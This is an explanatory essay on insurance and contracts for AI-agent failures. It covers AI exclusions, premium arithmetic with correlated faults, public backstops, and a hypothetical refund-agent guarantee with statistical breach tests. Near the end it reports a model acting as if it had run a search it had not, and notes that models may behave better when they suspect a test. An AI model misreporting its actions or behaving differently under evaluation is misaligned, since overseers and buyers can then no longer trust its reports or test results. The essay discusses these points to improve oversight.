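While these companies add AI cover, others are removing it from policies that businesses already have. Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. The Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for these policies. In January 2026 it introduced an exclusion for generative AI that insurers can add, according to the law firm Fenwick.

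W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes the exclusion as barring claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it could bar a claim against a company's directors just because an employee had used a chatbot to draft one of the disputed documents.

Regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AI Central reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the ones it had filed. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* says that most exclusions aren't yet in force, even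 though Armilla would gain customers if they were.

Many policies don't mention AI, which can be worse for the customer than a clear exclusion. A cyber insurer may argue that a wrong refund isn't a hack, while the company's professional liability insurer argues that its policy wasn't written to cover software that sometimes makes things up. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A narrow exclusion, however, makes clear what a business needs to insure separately. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Lloyd's made insurers state whether their property policies covered cyber losses, and Leung and colleagues see AI insurance following a similar path.

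### Building a premium

A premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's running costs and a return on the capital it keeps for bad years. An insurer might have 1,000 customers that each give an AI agent 20,000 tasks a year. If the agent makes a $50,000 mistake once in 100,000 tasks, each customer will have one every five years on average and lose an expected $10,000 a year.

The insurer expects 200 claims a year. If the mistakes are unrelated, the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of claims typically varies from the average, is √200, or about 14 claims. To survive a year three standard deviations worse than average, the insurer needs enough capital to pay 42 extra claims, which is $2.1 million, or $2,100 per customer.

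Suppose investors want a 10% return on this capital, and selling policies, assessing customers and handling claims takes 30% of the premium. Then

premium = (expected loss + cost of capital) / (1 − 0.30)

If there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes one extra $50,000 mistake at every customer, the expected annual loss rises by only $500 per customer. But the insurer would owe an extra $50 million in the year of the fault.

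| Per customer, per year | Unrelated mistakes only | With a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| Cost of capital | $210 (on $2,100) | $5,200 (on $52,000) |
| Running costs | $4,380 | $6,730 |
| Premium | $14,590 | $22,430 |

The shared fault raises expected losses by 5% but the premium by 54%, because most of the increase pays for capital that the insurer will almost never use.

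This calculation also assumes that the insurer knows the failure rate. Armilla's chief executive said the company can estimate the chance of failure by examining the model, without years of claims data, according to Thaler (2025). That is plausible for common errors, but rare ones are harder to measure. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, got the first policy based on AIUC-1 after more than 5,000 simulated attacks. By the rule of three, even 5,000 clean results would only show that the failure rate is below six in 10,000, a limit 60 times the rate in the example. An insurer that priced for that limit would need to charge about $860,000 a year for expected losses and running costs alone.

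### Why more customers don't remove a shared risk

Insurers describe the link between customers' losses with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when the losses are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose each customer's yearly loss has a standard deviation of *s*, and every pair of customers has the same correlation. The variance of the average loss across *n* customers combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) links between different customers:

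variance = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The standard deviation of the average loss is the square root of this:

*s* √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

| Customers | Standard deviation if *r* = 0 | Standard deviation if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32*s* | 0.38*s* |
| 100 | 0.10*s* | 0.24*s* |
| 1,000 | 0.03*s* | 0.23*s* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001*s* | 0.22*s* |

With 1,000 customers, a correlation of 0.05 between their losses makes the standard deviation of the average loss about seven times what it would be if the losses were uncorrelated. These customers spread risk about as well as 20 customers with uncorrelated losses. Selling more than 1,000 policies barely helps, because the standard deviation can't fall below *s*√*r*, where *s* is the standard deviation of one customer's loss and *r* is the correlation.

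Even a small correlation between customers' losses can leave an insurer unable to pay. In the premium example, the 1% chance of a shared fault produces a correlation of only 0.047, and the standard deviation of the average loss is then about $5,000 per customer. An insurer that held three times that amount per customer would have $15 million, but it would owe $50 million after the fault. It might look very profitable for decades before the fault occurred.

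The insurer can reduce this risk by covering customers of different models. If its 1,000 customers were divided equally among five models with unrelated faults, one bad update would cost it $10 million instead of $50 million. But a few companies supply the models behind many AI products, so customers who buy from different vendors may still share a fault. Leung and colleagues found no public product that protects insurers when one model's failure leads to claims against many of them. They expect insurers to first cap what they pay for any one AI provider's failure, as outage insurers can do for each cloud Region.

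### Can insurers make AI safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful, but an insurer can also reward precautions with a lower premium. "It creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", AIUC's founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025).

An insurer is better placed than its customers to learn which precautions work. A customer in the premium example has one disaster every five years, which teaches it almost nothing, while the insurer sees about 200 a year. If half its customers made their agents ask for approval before large payments, and this halved their mistakes, the insurer would expect about 50 claims a year from that group and 100 from the other. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The insurer would have to check that the first group wasn't more careful in other ways before offering a discount for the approval step. It couldn't learn this way about a fault that happens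 once a century, because it would have too few claims to compare.

Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, is the most useful precedent, though the evidence from it is mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that cyber insurance has improved security. Insurers make applicants answer long questionnaires about their safeguards and charge less to those with good safeguards. After a surge in ransomware claims around 2020, many insurers also began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity at login.

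However, for years before those requirements, many insurers paid little attention to security when setting prices. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined the pricing rules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers used detailed information about an applicant's security, but others charged a flat rate or relied mainly on the applicant's size and industry. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will do much better with AI. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI points instead to car insurers, which support safety training and monitor driving. Insurers also fund safety research through the IIHS, which checked Waymo's crash record.

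The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers demand precautions when claims are frequent and the precautions are easy to verify. For AI agents, insurers could require restricted access keys, tested backups and approval for large payments. There is much less reason to expect insurance to reduce flaws inside a model, because customers can't fix them and insurers can't easily inspect them.

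An audit also has to be honest to justify a discount. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The AI company chooses which agent to have certified and which auditor collects the other evidence. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis while being paid by the companies they rated.

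AIUC's founders reply that a lenient certificate would cost them money because they insure the agents they certify. That argument would be stronger if AIUC carried most of the risk, but Leung and colleagues classify it as a managing general agent, which sells policies backed by other insurers' capital. Such a company loses business if its policies perform badly, but the insurers behind it usually pay most of the claims. A buyer would learn more about AIUC's incentives from its share of the losses than from the certificate.

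### Losses larger than the company

Liability and insurance both work less well when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, a situation Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a company can lose no more than its assets, so it spends too little on safety. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover harm that it would otherwise leave to the victims.

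Suppose an AI company has $1 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million. A precaution that costs $5 million and halves the risk would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. Removing the liability cap from its contracts wouldn't change that, because the company can't pay more than it has.

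One remedy is to make such companies buy insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that insurers would then risk their own money on their judgments about safety, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer has little to lose. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Anthropic's insurance had already not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

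### People outside the contract

Many victims of a severe failure, such as a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi, would have no contract with the AI company. They could sue, but would struggle to prove negligence without the company's data.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. Member countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products sold after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability.

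The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't compensate businesses or cover purely financial losses. If a household robot's faulty software burned down a family's home in Lyon, the family could claim compensation from the maker. But PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its lost database, because it is a business, and Jake Moffatt couldn't have claimed for his airfare, because his loss was purely financial. Most of the losses that AI contracts leave with business customers will therefore stay there. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so Shavell's problem remains for the largest accidents.

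### Public backstops

Allen's paper proposes four ways for the US government to help the insurance market. A federal database of AI incidents, run by the standards agency NIST, would give insurers some of the data they lack. State insurance regulators would set up a working group on AI insurance. The government would license independent organizations to check AI systems. It would also phase in a public backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

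Congress is already considering the third idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a June 2026 draft bill that would have licensed organizations oversee the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. Fathom campaigns for this approach.

The model for Allen's backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any costs beyond that. Because all operators would pay for one operator's accident, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

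That arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. The nuclear industry can divide the cost among about 95 reactors. If five large AI developers had to split $16 billion equally, each would owe $3.2 billion, and a shared weakness could put several of them in trouble at once. It is also easier to show that a reactor leaked radiation than that a particular model caused a loss.

Terrorism insurance is another precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to pay much of insurers' losses from future attacks above a deductible. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the government also makes insurers estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Such estimates could show that twenty insurers all depend on the same AI model, which no single insurer can see from its own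 policies, though they wouldn't show how likely a disaster is.

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and consider a government backstop the most prone to moral hazard and the least likely to come soon. If the government covered losses above $10 billion for free, AI companies would have little financial reason to prevent accidents that cost more than that. A fee based on risk could correct this, but the government, like a private insurer, would then have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

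## A worked contract for rare misbehavior by a refund agent

This contract and its figures are hypothetical. An online travel company buys an AI agent that handles 200,000 refund requests a month. The seller guarantees that the agent will make at most one unauthorized payment per 50,000 requests, or four a month. Each unauthorized payment costs the buyer $3,000 on average, so the expected loss at the guaranteed limit is $12,000 a month, or six cents per request.

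| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent pays over $100 more than the buyer's written refund policy allows, or pays someone who isn't entitled to the money |
| Requests counted | Every refund request from a real customer counts once |
| Logs | Both companies keep a copy of each request's messages, the records the agent consulted, its checks and payments, and the software version |
| Adjudication | A reviewer whom both companies choose and pay decides disputed cases within 15 days |
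| Buyer's duties | The buyer keeps its policy and booking records correct, has staff approve payments above $10,000, reports suspected events within 30 days and tries to recover the money |
| Version | The seller changes the model, instructions, tools or settings only after a retest |
| Payment | The seller pays 75% of the loss from each event |
| Security | A bank guarantees up to $200,000 of what the seller owes |

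### Defining the event and counting requests

The buyer's refund policy determines which payments count as unauthorized. If a customer talks the agent into an exception the policy doesn't allow, the payment counts, because resisting persuasion is part of the agent's job. If a customer sends a forged medical certificate and the policy requires the agent to accept medical certificates, the payment doesn't count, because a careful employee would have made it too. A payment also doesn't count if the policy can reasonably be read either way, which gives the buyer a reason to write the policy clearly.

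Wrong payments are a realistic event for the contract to cover. In the simulated customer-service job that Rabanser and colleagues used, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The draft does not cover refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. Customers usually complain about those, so the buyer can find and correct them without a guarantee.

The unit of counting matters as much as the event. If the seller could count messages instead of requests, and a request took ten messages on average, the same four payments would give a rate of one in 500,000. The mix of requests matters too, because a buyer that settled simple refunds with ordinary software and sent the agent only the difficult ones would raise the failure rate without any change in the agent. The contract can follow engine guarantees, which assume a minimum flight length, and let the seller adjust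 the rate if, say, more than 5% of requests involve over $1,000.

### Logs and adjudication

The log should show what the agent did throughout a request, including which records it looked up and whether it checked the customer's identity. Both companies should also compare the log with the payment processor's records, because they need to find any payment missing from the log. Logging is harder if the agent hands part of the work to another company's agent. As *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* points out, the main protocol for such handoffs lets agents hide their plans and tools, which makes it harder to assign liability.

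The adjudicator must be far more accurate than the agent. If half of all requests lead to a payment, the agent makes 100,000 payments a month. A reviewer who mistakenly judged one in 10,000 proper payments improper would create ten false events a month, more than twice the number of real ones the guarantee allows. So automatic checks can select suspicious payments, but a person should confirm each one before the seller owes anything.

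Even experts make mistakes when they set the standard. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A policy for real refunds will have gaps too. The adjudicator's rulings should become part of the policy so that the two companies argue about each gap only once.

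Some cases will be impossible to decide. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a format for specifying what a business agent may do, treats an undecided verdict as a failure when a safety rule is at stake. This keeps a seller from benefiting from its own poor records. But ten undecidable payments a month, some of them perhaps the buyer's fault, would outnumber the four real events. A fairer version would count an undecided case against the company that failed to keep the missing record.

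### The buyer's duties and the model version

If the buyer's booking system lists a flight as canceled when it wasn't, the agent may refund it in good faith, and the seller shouldn't pay. But a seller could use this exception to escape almost any claim, since most companies have some bad records. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests allowing this kind of exception only if the seller promptly reports the buyer's failure, limits the damage where it reasonably can, keeps doing the unaffected work and shows that the failure caused the missed target.

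The version fixed in the contract has to cover more than the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. The rates often changed more while one model was in service than when a new model replaced it. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this, so the draft contract treats a new instruction as an update.

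Before releasing an update, the seller could run last month's 200,000 requests through the new version with a simulated payment system. At the guaranteed rate, the new version would make about four unauthorized payments. If the update made failures ten times as common, there would be about 40, and the seller would know not to release it. If the update only doubled the rate, there would be about eight, which could also happen by chance at the guaranteed rate.

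The guarantee has to stay in force after an update, or a seller could escape it by updating often. Urgent security fixes are the hardest case, because delaying them for a retest may be more dangerous than releasing them untested. The seller could release such a fix immediately and retest afterwards, with the guarantee still in force.

### How many events show a breach?

Four unauthorized payments a month is an average, so a month with six doesn't prove that the seller broke its promise. If events are independent and the expected number is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events follows the Poisson distribution:

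*e*⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

Adding up these chances shows how often a given trigger would penalize a seller that kept its promise, and how often it would penalize one that didn't.

| Trigger | Seller at the promised rate | Rate 50% too high | Rate twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 events in a month | 2% | 15% | 41% |
| 19 events in a quarter | 4% | 44% | 87% |
| 61 events in a year | 4% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

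The monthly trigger is fair to the seller but misses a doubled rate more often than it catches one. Running it three times in a quarter would catch a doubled rate at least once 79% of the time, with a 6% chance of penalizing a compliant seller. A single quarterly test catches a doubled rate more often and penalizes a compliant seller less often, because it pools all three months of evidence. The yearly test is better still, but by the time it runs, a seller with a doubled rate has cost the buyer an extra $144,000.

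All of these figures depend on events being unrelated. But a customer who discovers a way to trick the agent may use it several times or post it online. If unauthorized payments always came in groups of three, a seller that averaged 12 payments a quarter would have about an 11% chance of reaching 19, instead of 4%. The contract could count payments with the same cause as one event in the breach test but still require the seller to pay for each.

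### A test the buyer can check at any time

A buyer may not want to wait for the end of the quarter, especially if it can cancel whenever it likes. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom to cancel can make otherwise workable payment schemes fail. The paper considers a seller that may secretly send requests to a cheaper, worse model. If the buyer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the seller gets paid once however long it takes, so the cheaper model may be more profitable. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time in tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. If the buyer pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the seller never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model.

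Their solution ties payment to a running comparison of two explanations for the results so far. Applied to the refund agent, the comparison would be between the promised rate of four events a month and a doubled rate of eight. After *t* months and *N* events, the evidence for the doubled rate is

*M* = 2ᴺ *e*⁻⁴ᵗ

Every event doubles *M*, and every month without one divides it by about 55. If the contract defines a breach as *M* exceeding 20, a seller that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of ever being penalized, no matter how often the buyer checks or when the buyer leaves. The quarterly trigger would have about a 14% chance of penalizing that seller at least once in a year.

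The running test requires 11 events by the end of the first month, 22 by the end of the third, or 74 by the end of the first year. If the seller's rate were double from the start, the test would detect this after a little over two months on average.

The test is much slower if the agent gets worse later. A year at the promised rate pushes *M* so low that it would take almost another year at the doubled rate to reach 20. The contract should therefore restart the test after each update, when the rate is most likely to change. Each restart gives the seller a new 5% risk of an undeserved penalty, which both companies can include in the price.

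Velasevic and colleagues assume buyers have enough bargaining power to set such terms, which is doubtful for most customers of a large AI company. A travel company might get these terms from a smaller firm that builds refund agents on someone else's model.

### What audits miss

The breach test works only if someone finds the unauthorized payments. If auditors review a random 2% of requests, they will find an average of 0.08 such payments a month at the promised rate, or about one a year. Even if the true rate were double, they would have a 15% chance of finding none in a year.

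Each review takes three minutes of a reviewer's time and costs $1.50, so reviewing every request would cost $300,000 a month, far more than the $12,000 of losses it would find. Even the 2% audit costs $6,000 a month, half the expected loss.

A low detection rate also weakens the incentive. If the seller owes $2,250 per event but auditors find only 2% of events, each event costs the seller $45 on average. The contract could compensate by setting the payment 50 times higher, at $112,500 per detected event. But auditors would find an average of one event a year, so the seller's bill would depend almost entirely on luck.

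Targeted checks are more practical. Software could compare every payment with the booking and the policy, and send the most suspicious 1% of requests to a reviewer. The reviews would cost $3,000 a month. If the software flagged 90% of unauthorized payments, reviewers would see an average of 3.6 of the four expected each month, which is enough for the breach test.

The companies would have to measure that 90% as well, for example by planting 50 fake unauthorized payments in a copy of the records. If the software found 45 of them, its true detection rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. The seller shouldn't run this software alone, because the seller would owe less if the software missed more. The planted payments also have to resemble real mistakes, and the test can't cover kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

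Near misses can give an earlier warning. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of a task, not only the result, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout. An agent might skip the identity check in one request out of 500 and still pay the right person almost every time. It would skip the check 400 times a month, so a doubling would be obvious within days. The contract shouldn't charge for skipped checks as if they were losses, but a sudden rise could entitle the buyer to an investigation.

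### Paying for each event

The draft makes the seller pay for every event, even when it keeps its promise. The alternative is to pay a fixed sum only after a breach. A penalty of about $43,000 for 19 or more events in a quarter would make a doubled rate cost the seller $36,000 more on average, the same as the extra loss to the buyer. The two designs give very different incentives at other rates:

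| Expected events in a quarter | Buyer's loss before payment | Seller's average payment with the penalty | Seller's average payment at 75% per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (half the promised rate) | $18,000 | About $0 | $13,500 |
| 12 (the promised rate) | $36,000 | $1,600 | $27,000 |
| 24 | $72,000 | $37,500 | $54,000 |
| 48 | $144,000 | $43,000 | $108,000 |

With the penalty, a seller that halves the promised rate saves only $1,600 a quarter, though the buyer's losses fall by $18,000. A seller that reaches 19 events in February has no financial reason to prevent the next one until April. With payment per event, the seller saves 75% of every loss it prevents, whatever the rate.

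Because of double moral hazard, the buyer bears the other 25%, which still gives it a reason to keep its records accurate and chase the customer for the money. The 75% share assumes that the seller can do three times as much as the buyer to prevent losses.

Payment per event has drawbacks. The companies have to agree on about four cases every month, instead of arguing only after a bad quarter. If each case took $500 of the adjudicator's time, the reviews would cost $2,000 a month. The seller will also add its expected payments to the price. At the promised rate, these come to $9,000 a month, or 4.5 cents per request, which is small compared with a fee like Fin's $0.99 per resolved conversation.

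Breach still needs its own consequence, because a buyer that recovers 75% of its losses may still want to leave a seller that can't keep its promise. The contract can let the buyer cancel without a fee when the running test indicates a breach. An occasional false result would then matter less, since the seller would lose a customer it might have lost anyway and wouldn't owe a large penalty.

### Making sure the seller can pay

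In an ordinary year, the seller would owe this buyer $108,000. The bank guarantee is for a year when something goes badly wrong. If a faulty update made unauthorized payments 100 times as common for three days, the agent would make about 40 of them, and the seller would owe an extra $90,000. If a bank charged 2% a year for its $200,000 guarantee, it would cost $4,000, or less than a fifth of a cent per request.

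The seller faces a bigger risk from its other customers, because their losses would be correlated. With 100 customers of this size, the same three days would cost the seller $9 million, ten times what it owes them all in a normal month. Bank guarantees for all of them would total $20 million, and the bank would probably want the seller to set aside much of that as collateral. A young company may not have that much, so it would need insurance or a lower limit for each customer.

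The contract could limit the loss by automatically pausing the agent whenever software finds three clearly unauthorized payments in one day. At the promised rate, this would happen by chance only about once in seven or eight years. After the faulty update, the third such payment would occur within about five hours, before most of the damage. For this to work, the software must raise few false alarms, and staff must handle about 6,700 refund requests for each day the agent is paused.

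### The limit at one in 50 million

The same contract can't cover a much rarer disaster, even one with the same expected loss. Suppose the agent might give a criminal the login to the company's payment account, at a cost of $3 million. If that happens once in 50 million requests, the expected loss is again six cents per request. By the rule of three, the seller would need about 150 million requests without such an event to support the claimed rate. This buyer would take more than 60 years to reach that number, and the seller would have replaced the agent many times by then.

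Breach tests and payments per event don't work here, because the seller's record can't show whether it is good or terrible until the first disaster, which would cost $3 million. Even if the true rate were 100 times what the seller claimed, the buyer would expect only one disaster every two and a half months.

If a hundred buyers of this size pooled their data, they would cover 150 million requests in seven and a half months. They could also check the original guarantee in a week. In that time they would expect about 93 unauthorized payments at the promised rate and 187 at twice that rate, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

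But pooled requests count as one sample only if all the buyers use the same version of the agent in much the same way. Buyers with different policies, tools and permissions run different risks, and the average could hide a fault that affected only one of them. A buyer that detects only half its losses would also make the agent look safer than it is for every buyer. Competitors may not want to share refund records, so a neutral body would have to collect them and check how each buyer counts losses. The seller could use the data it already holds, but it has an interest in the result.

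For the payment-account disaster, a hard restriction is worth more than a guarantee. An agent that never has access to the login can't give it away, and the buyer can verify the restriction in an afternoon.

### What tests can show before the sale

A seller could test the one-in-50,000 guarantee by running 150,000 requests and requiring no failures, but an agent with half the guaranteed failure rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. A fairer test would run 1.05 million requests, as many as the buyer receives in five months, and allow up to 13 failures. The same agent would then pass about 83% of the time, while one exactly at the guaranteed rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

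Estimating the rate precisely takes even more runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about ten million runs. The refund agent would need five million.

Kim and colleagues found a way to reduce this number. They wrote templates for school math problems, such as one about colored golf balls, and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. On the golf-ball problem, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method starts with random versions, shifts toward values that have caused failures, and then adjusts the estimate to account for testing those values more often. At best, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing, but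 the reduction was usually less than tenfold. They tested it only on three small models.

A refund agent may also have weak spots, such as bookings that the company has already partly refunded. Suppose these bookings make up 1% of requests and cause 80% of the failures. Even the best split of tests between them and other requests would cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 3.5, because the remaining failures are scattered over the other 99% of requests. If the weak spot caused 99% of failures, the factor would be about 25. Targeted testing therefore works best for failures that the seller could mostly remove by fixing one known problem.

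Other methods look for rare outputs instead of rare inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most of the prompts tested, 1,000 well-chosen samples estimated the chance of a harmful answer about as well as 10,000 ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't require training a second model to choose the samples. Using a tenth as many cases would make the test for the one-in-50,000 guarantee affordable, but a guarantee of one in 50 million would still take 15 million cases to test.

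Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts can go further, but with less accuracy. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for a warning system but too imprecise for setting a price. An error of a factor of ten either way would put the refund agent's expected loss anywhere from 0.6 to 60 cents per request. The method also assumes that test prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use.

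Williams and colleagues made the resemblance closer by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having a new model write the next reply, and counting the misbehavior. Their forecasts still depend on future conversations being like past ones. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst was for a model that used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. Most of their largest errors seemed to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce.

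This is probably the most useful method for a refund agent, since the buyer already has thousands of past requests. But the researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about three in 100,000, above the two in 100,000 that the seller promises here. They also warn that simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations.

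Replays also have the advantage that a model is less likely to recognize them as tests. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real customers, so a clean result before the sale is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick out tests, it correctly labeled at least 98.9% of runs from standard tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at rates much closer to those for real ones.

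### How existing proposals compare

Existing proposals deal with logs, updates and emergency stops better than with the failure rate. *AgentSLA* lets companies write an agreement that software can read. Each guarantee names an agent, a numerical target and the conditions under which the guarantee applies. These conditions could include some of the buyer's duties, such as keeping payments under $10,000 unless staff approve them.

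But users can't add their own measures, so they couldn't specify one for unauthorized payments. The target in the worked example is an average of less than one second to the first token over the last ten messages. Ten requests are too few to measure a rare event, since they have only a one-in-5,000 chance of containing an unauthorized payment. The language can also compare one period with the next to detect a decline. For the refund agent, two months at the same true rate would typically differ by about three events, so a naive comparison would often raise a false alarm. The published language includes no payment for missing a target.

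Law firms come closer to a full contract. Mayer Brown recommends acceptance tests based on statistical performance, since one successful run proves little about an agent whose behavior varies. It also recommends joint control over changes to models and instructions, and access to detailed logs. The acceptance test would need to be large, because a thousand clean cases would only show that the failure rate is below three in 1,000, which is 150 times the rate promised here.

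Mayer Brown suggests that the party able to control a decision should bear more of its risk, and the 75% share follows that principle. But the firm also writes, "Neither party can model the risk well", about the harm agents might cause, and it expects arguments over liability to shape many deals until standard terms develop. The refund contract avoids part of this problem by covering one narrow loss that both companies can count.

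Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes clauses that let the buyer suspend an agent even if the seller objects, or require the seller to retrain it by a deadline. Some contracts also require a new agent to run alongside the existing process, without making live decisions, until it has proved reliable. A month of this would test the refund agent in 200,000 realistic trials at no risk to customers. These clauses limit future harm, but the companies would still have to agree on a failure rate and on payment for losses that have already happened.

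Governments could have more influence because they buy so much software. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for federal agencies, proposed a clause for AI contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft included performance standards and would have overridden sellers' own terms. Industry objected, and GSA published a narrower version in June.

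The June version deals mainly with who owns government data, where models come from and whether they follow "unbiased AI principles". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a contractor that breaks those principles gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem. If it doesn't, and the government ends the contract for that reason, the contractor pays reasonable costs of shutting the system down. AI contracts rarely include a financial consequence for how a model behaves. But this one depends on an official's judgment of whether the model is truthful and neutral, and the amount isn't tied to the harm a wrong answer caused. The clause is more useful for assigning responsibility, because it gives separate duties to the companies that develop, host, adapt and deliver a model.

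The European Union's model clauses are closer to the refund contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) would have suppliers test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppliers would also have to keep automatic logs, reassess the system after a substantial modification and correct it immediately if it stops meeting the requirements. The buyer could require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment. The clauses aren't binding, and there is a separate template for systems that aren't high-risk, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

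The clauses leave the accuracy measures and targets to an annex that the parties write. Albert Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary gives little guidance on applying the clauses. A public agency could write "one unauthorized payment per 50,000 requests" in the annex, but it would still need rules for counting requests, finding the payments and deciding when the total is too high to attribute to chance. The agency could put the seller's 75% share in the main agreement, to which the model clauses are attached.
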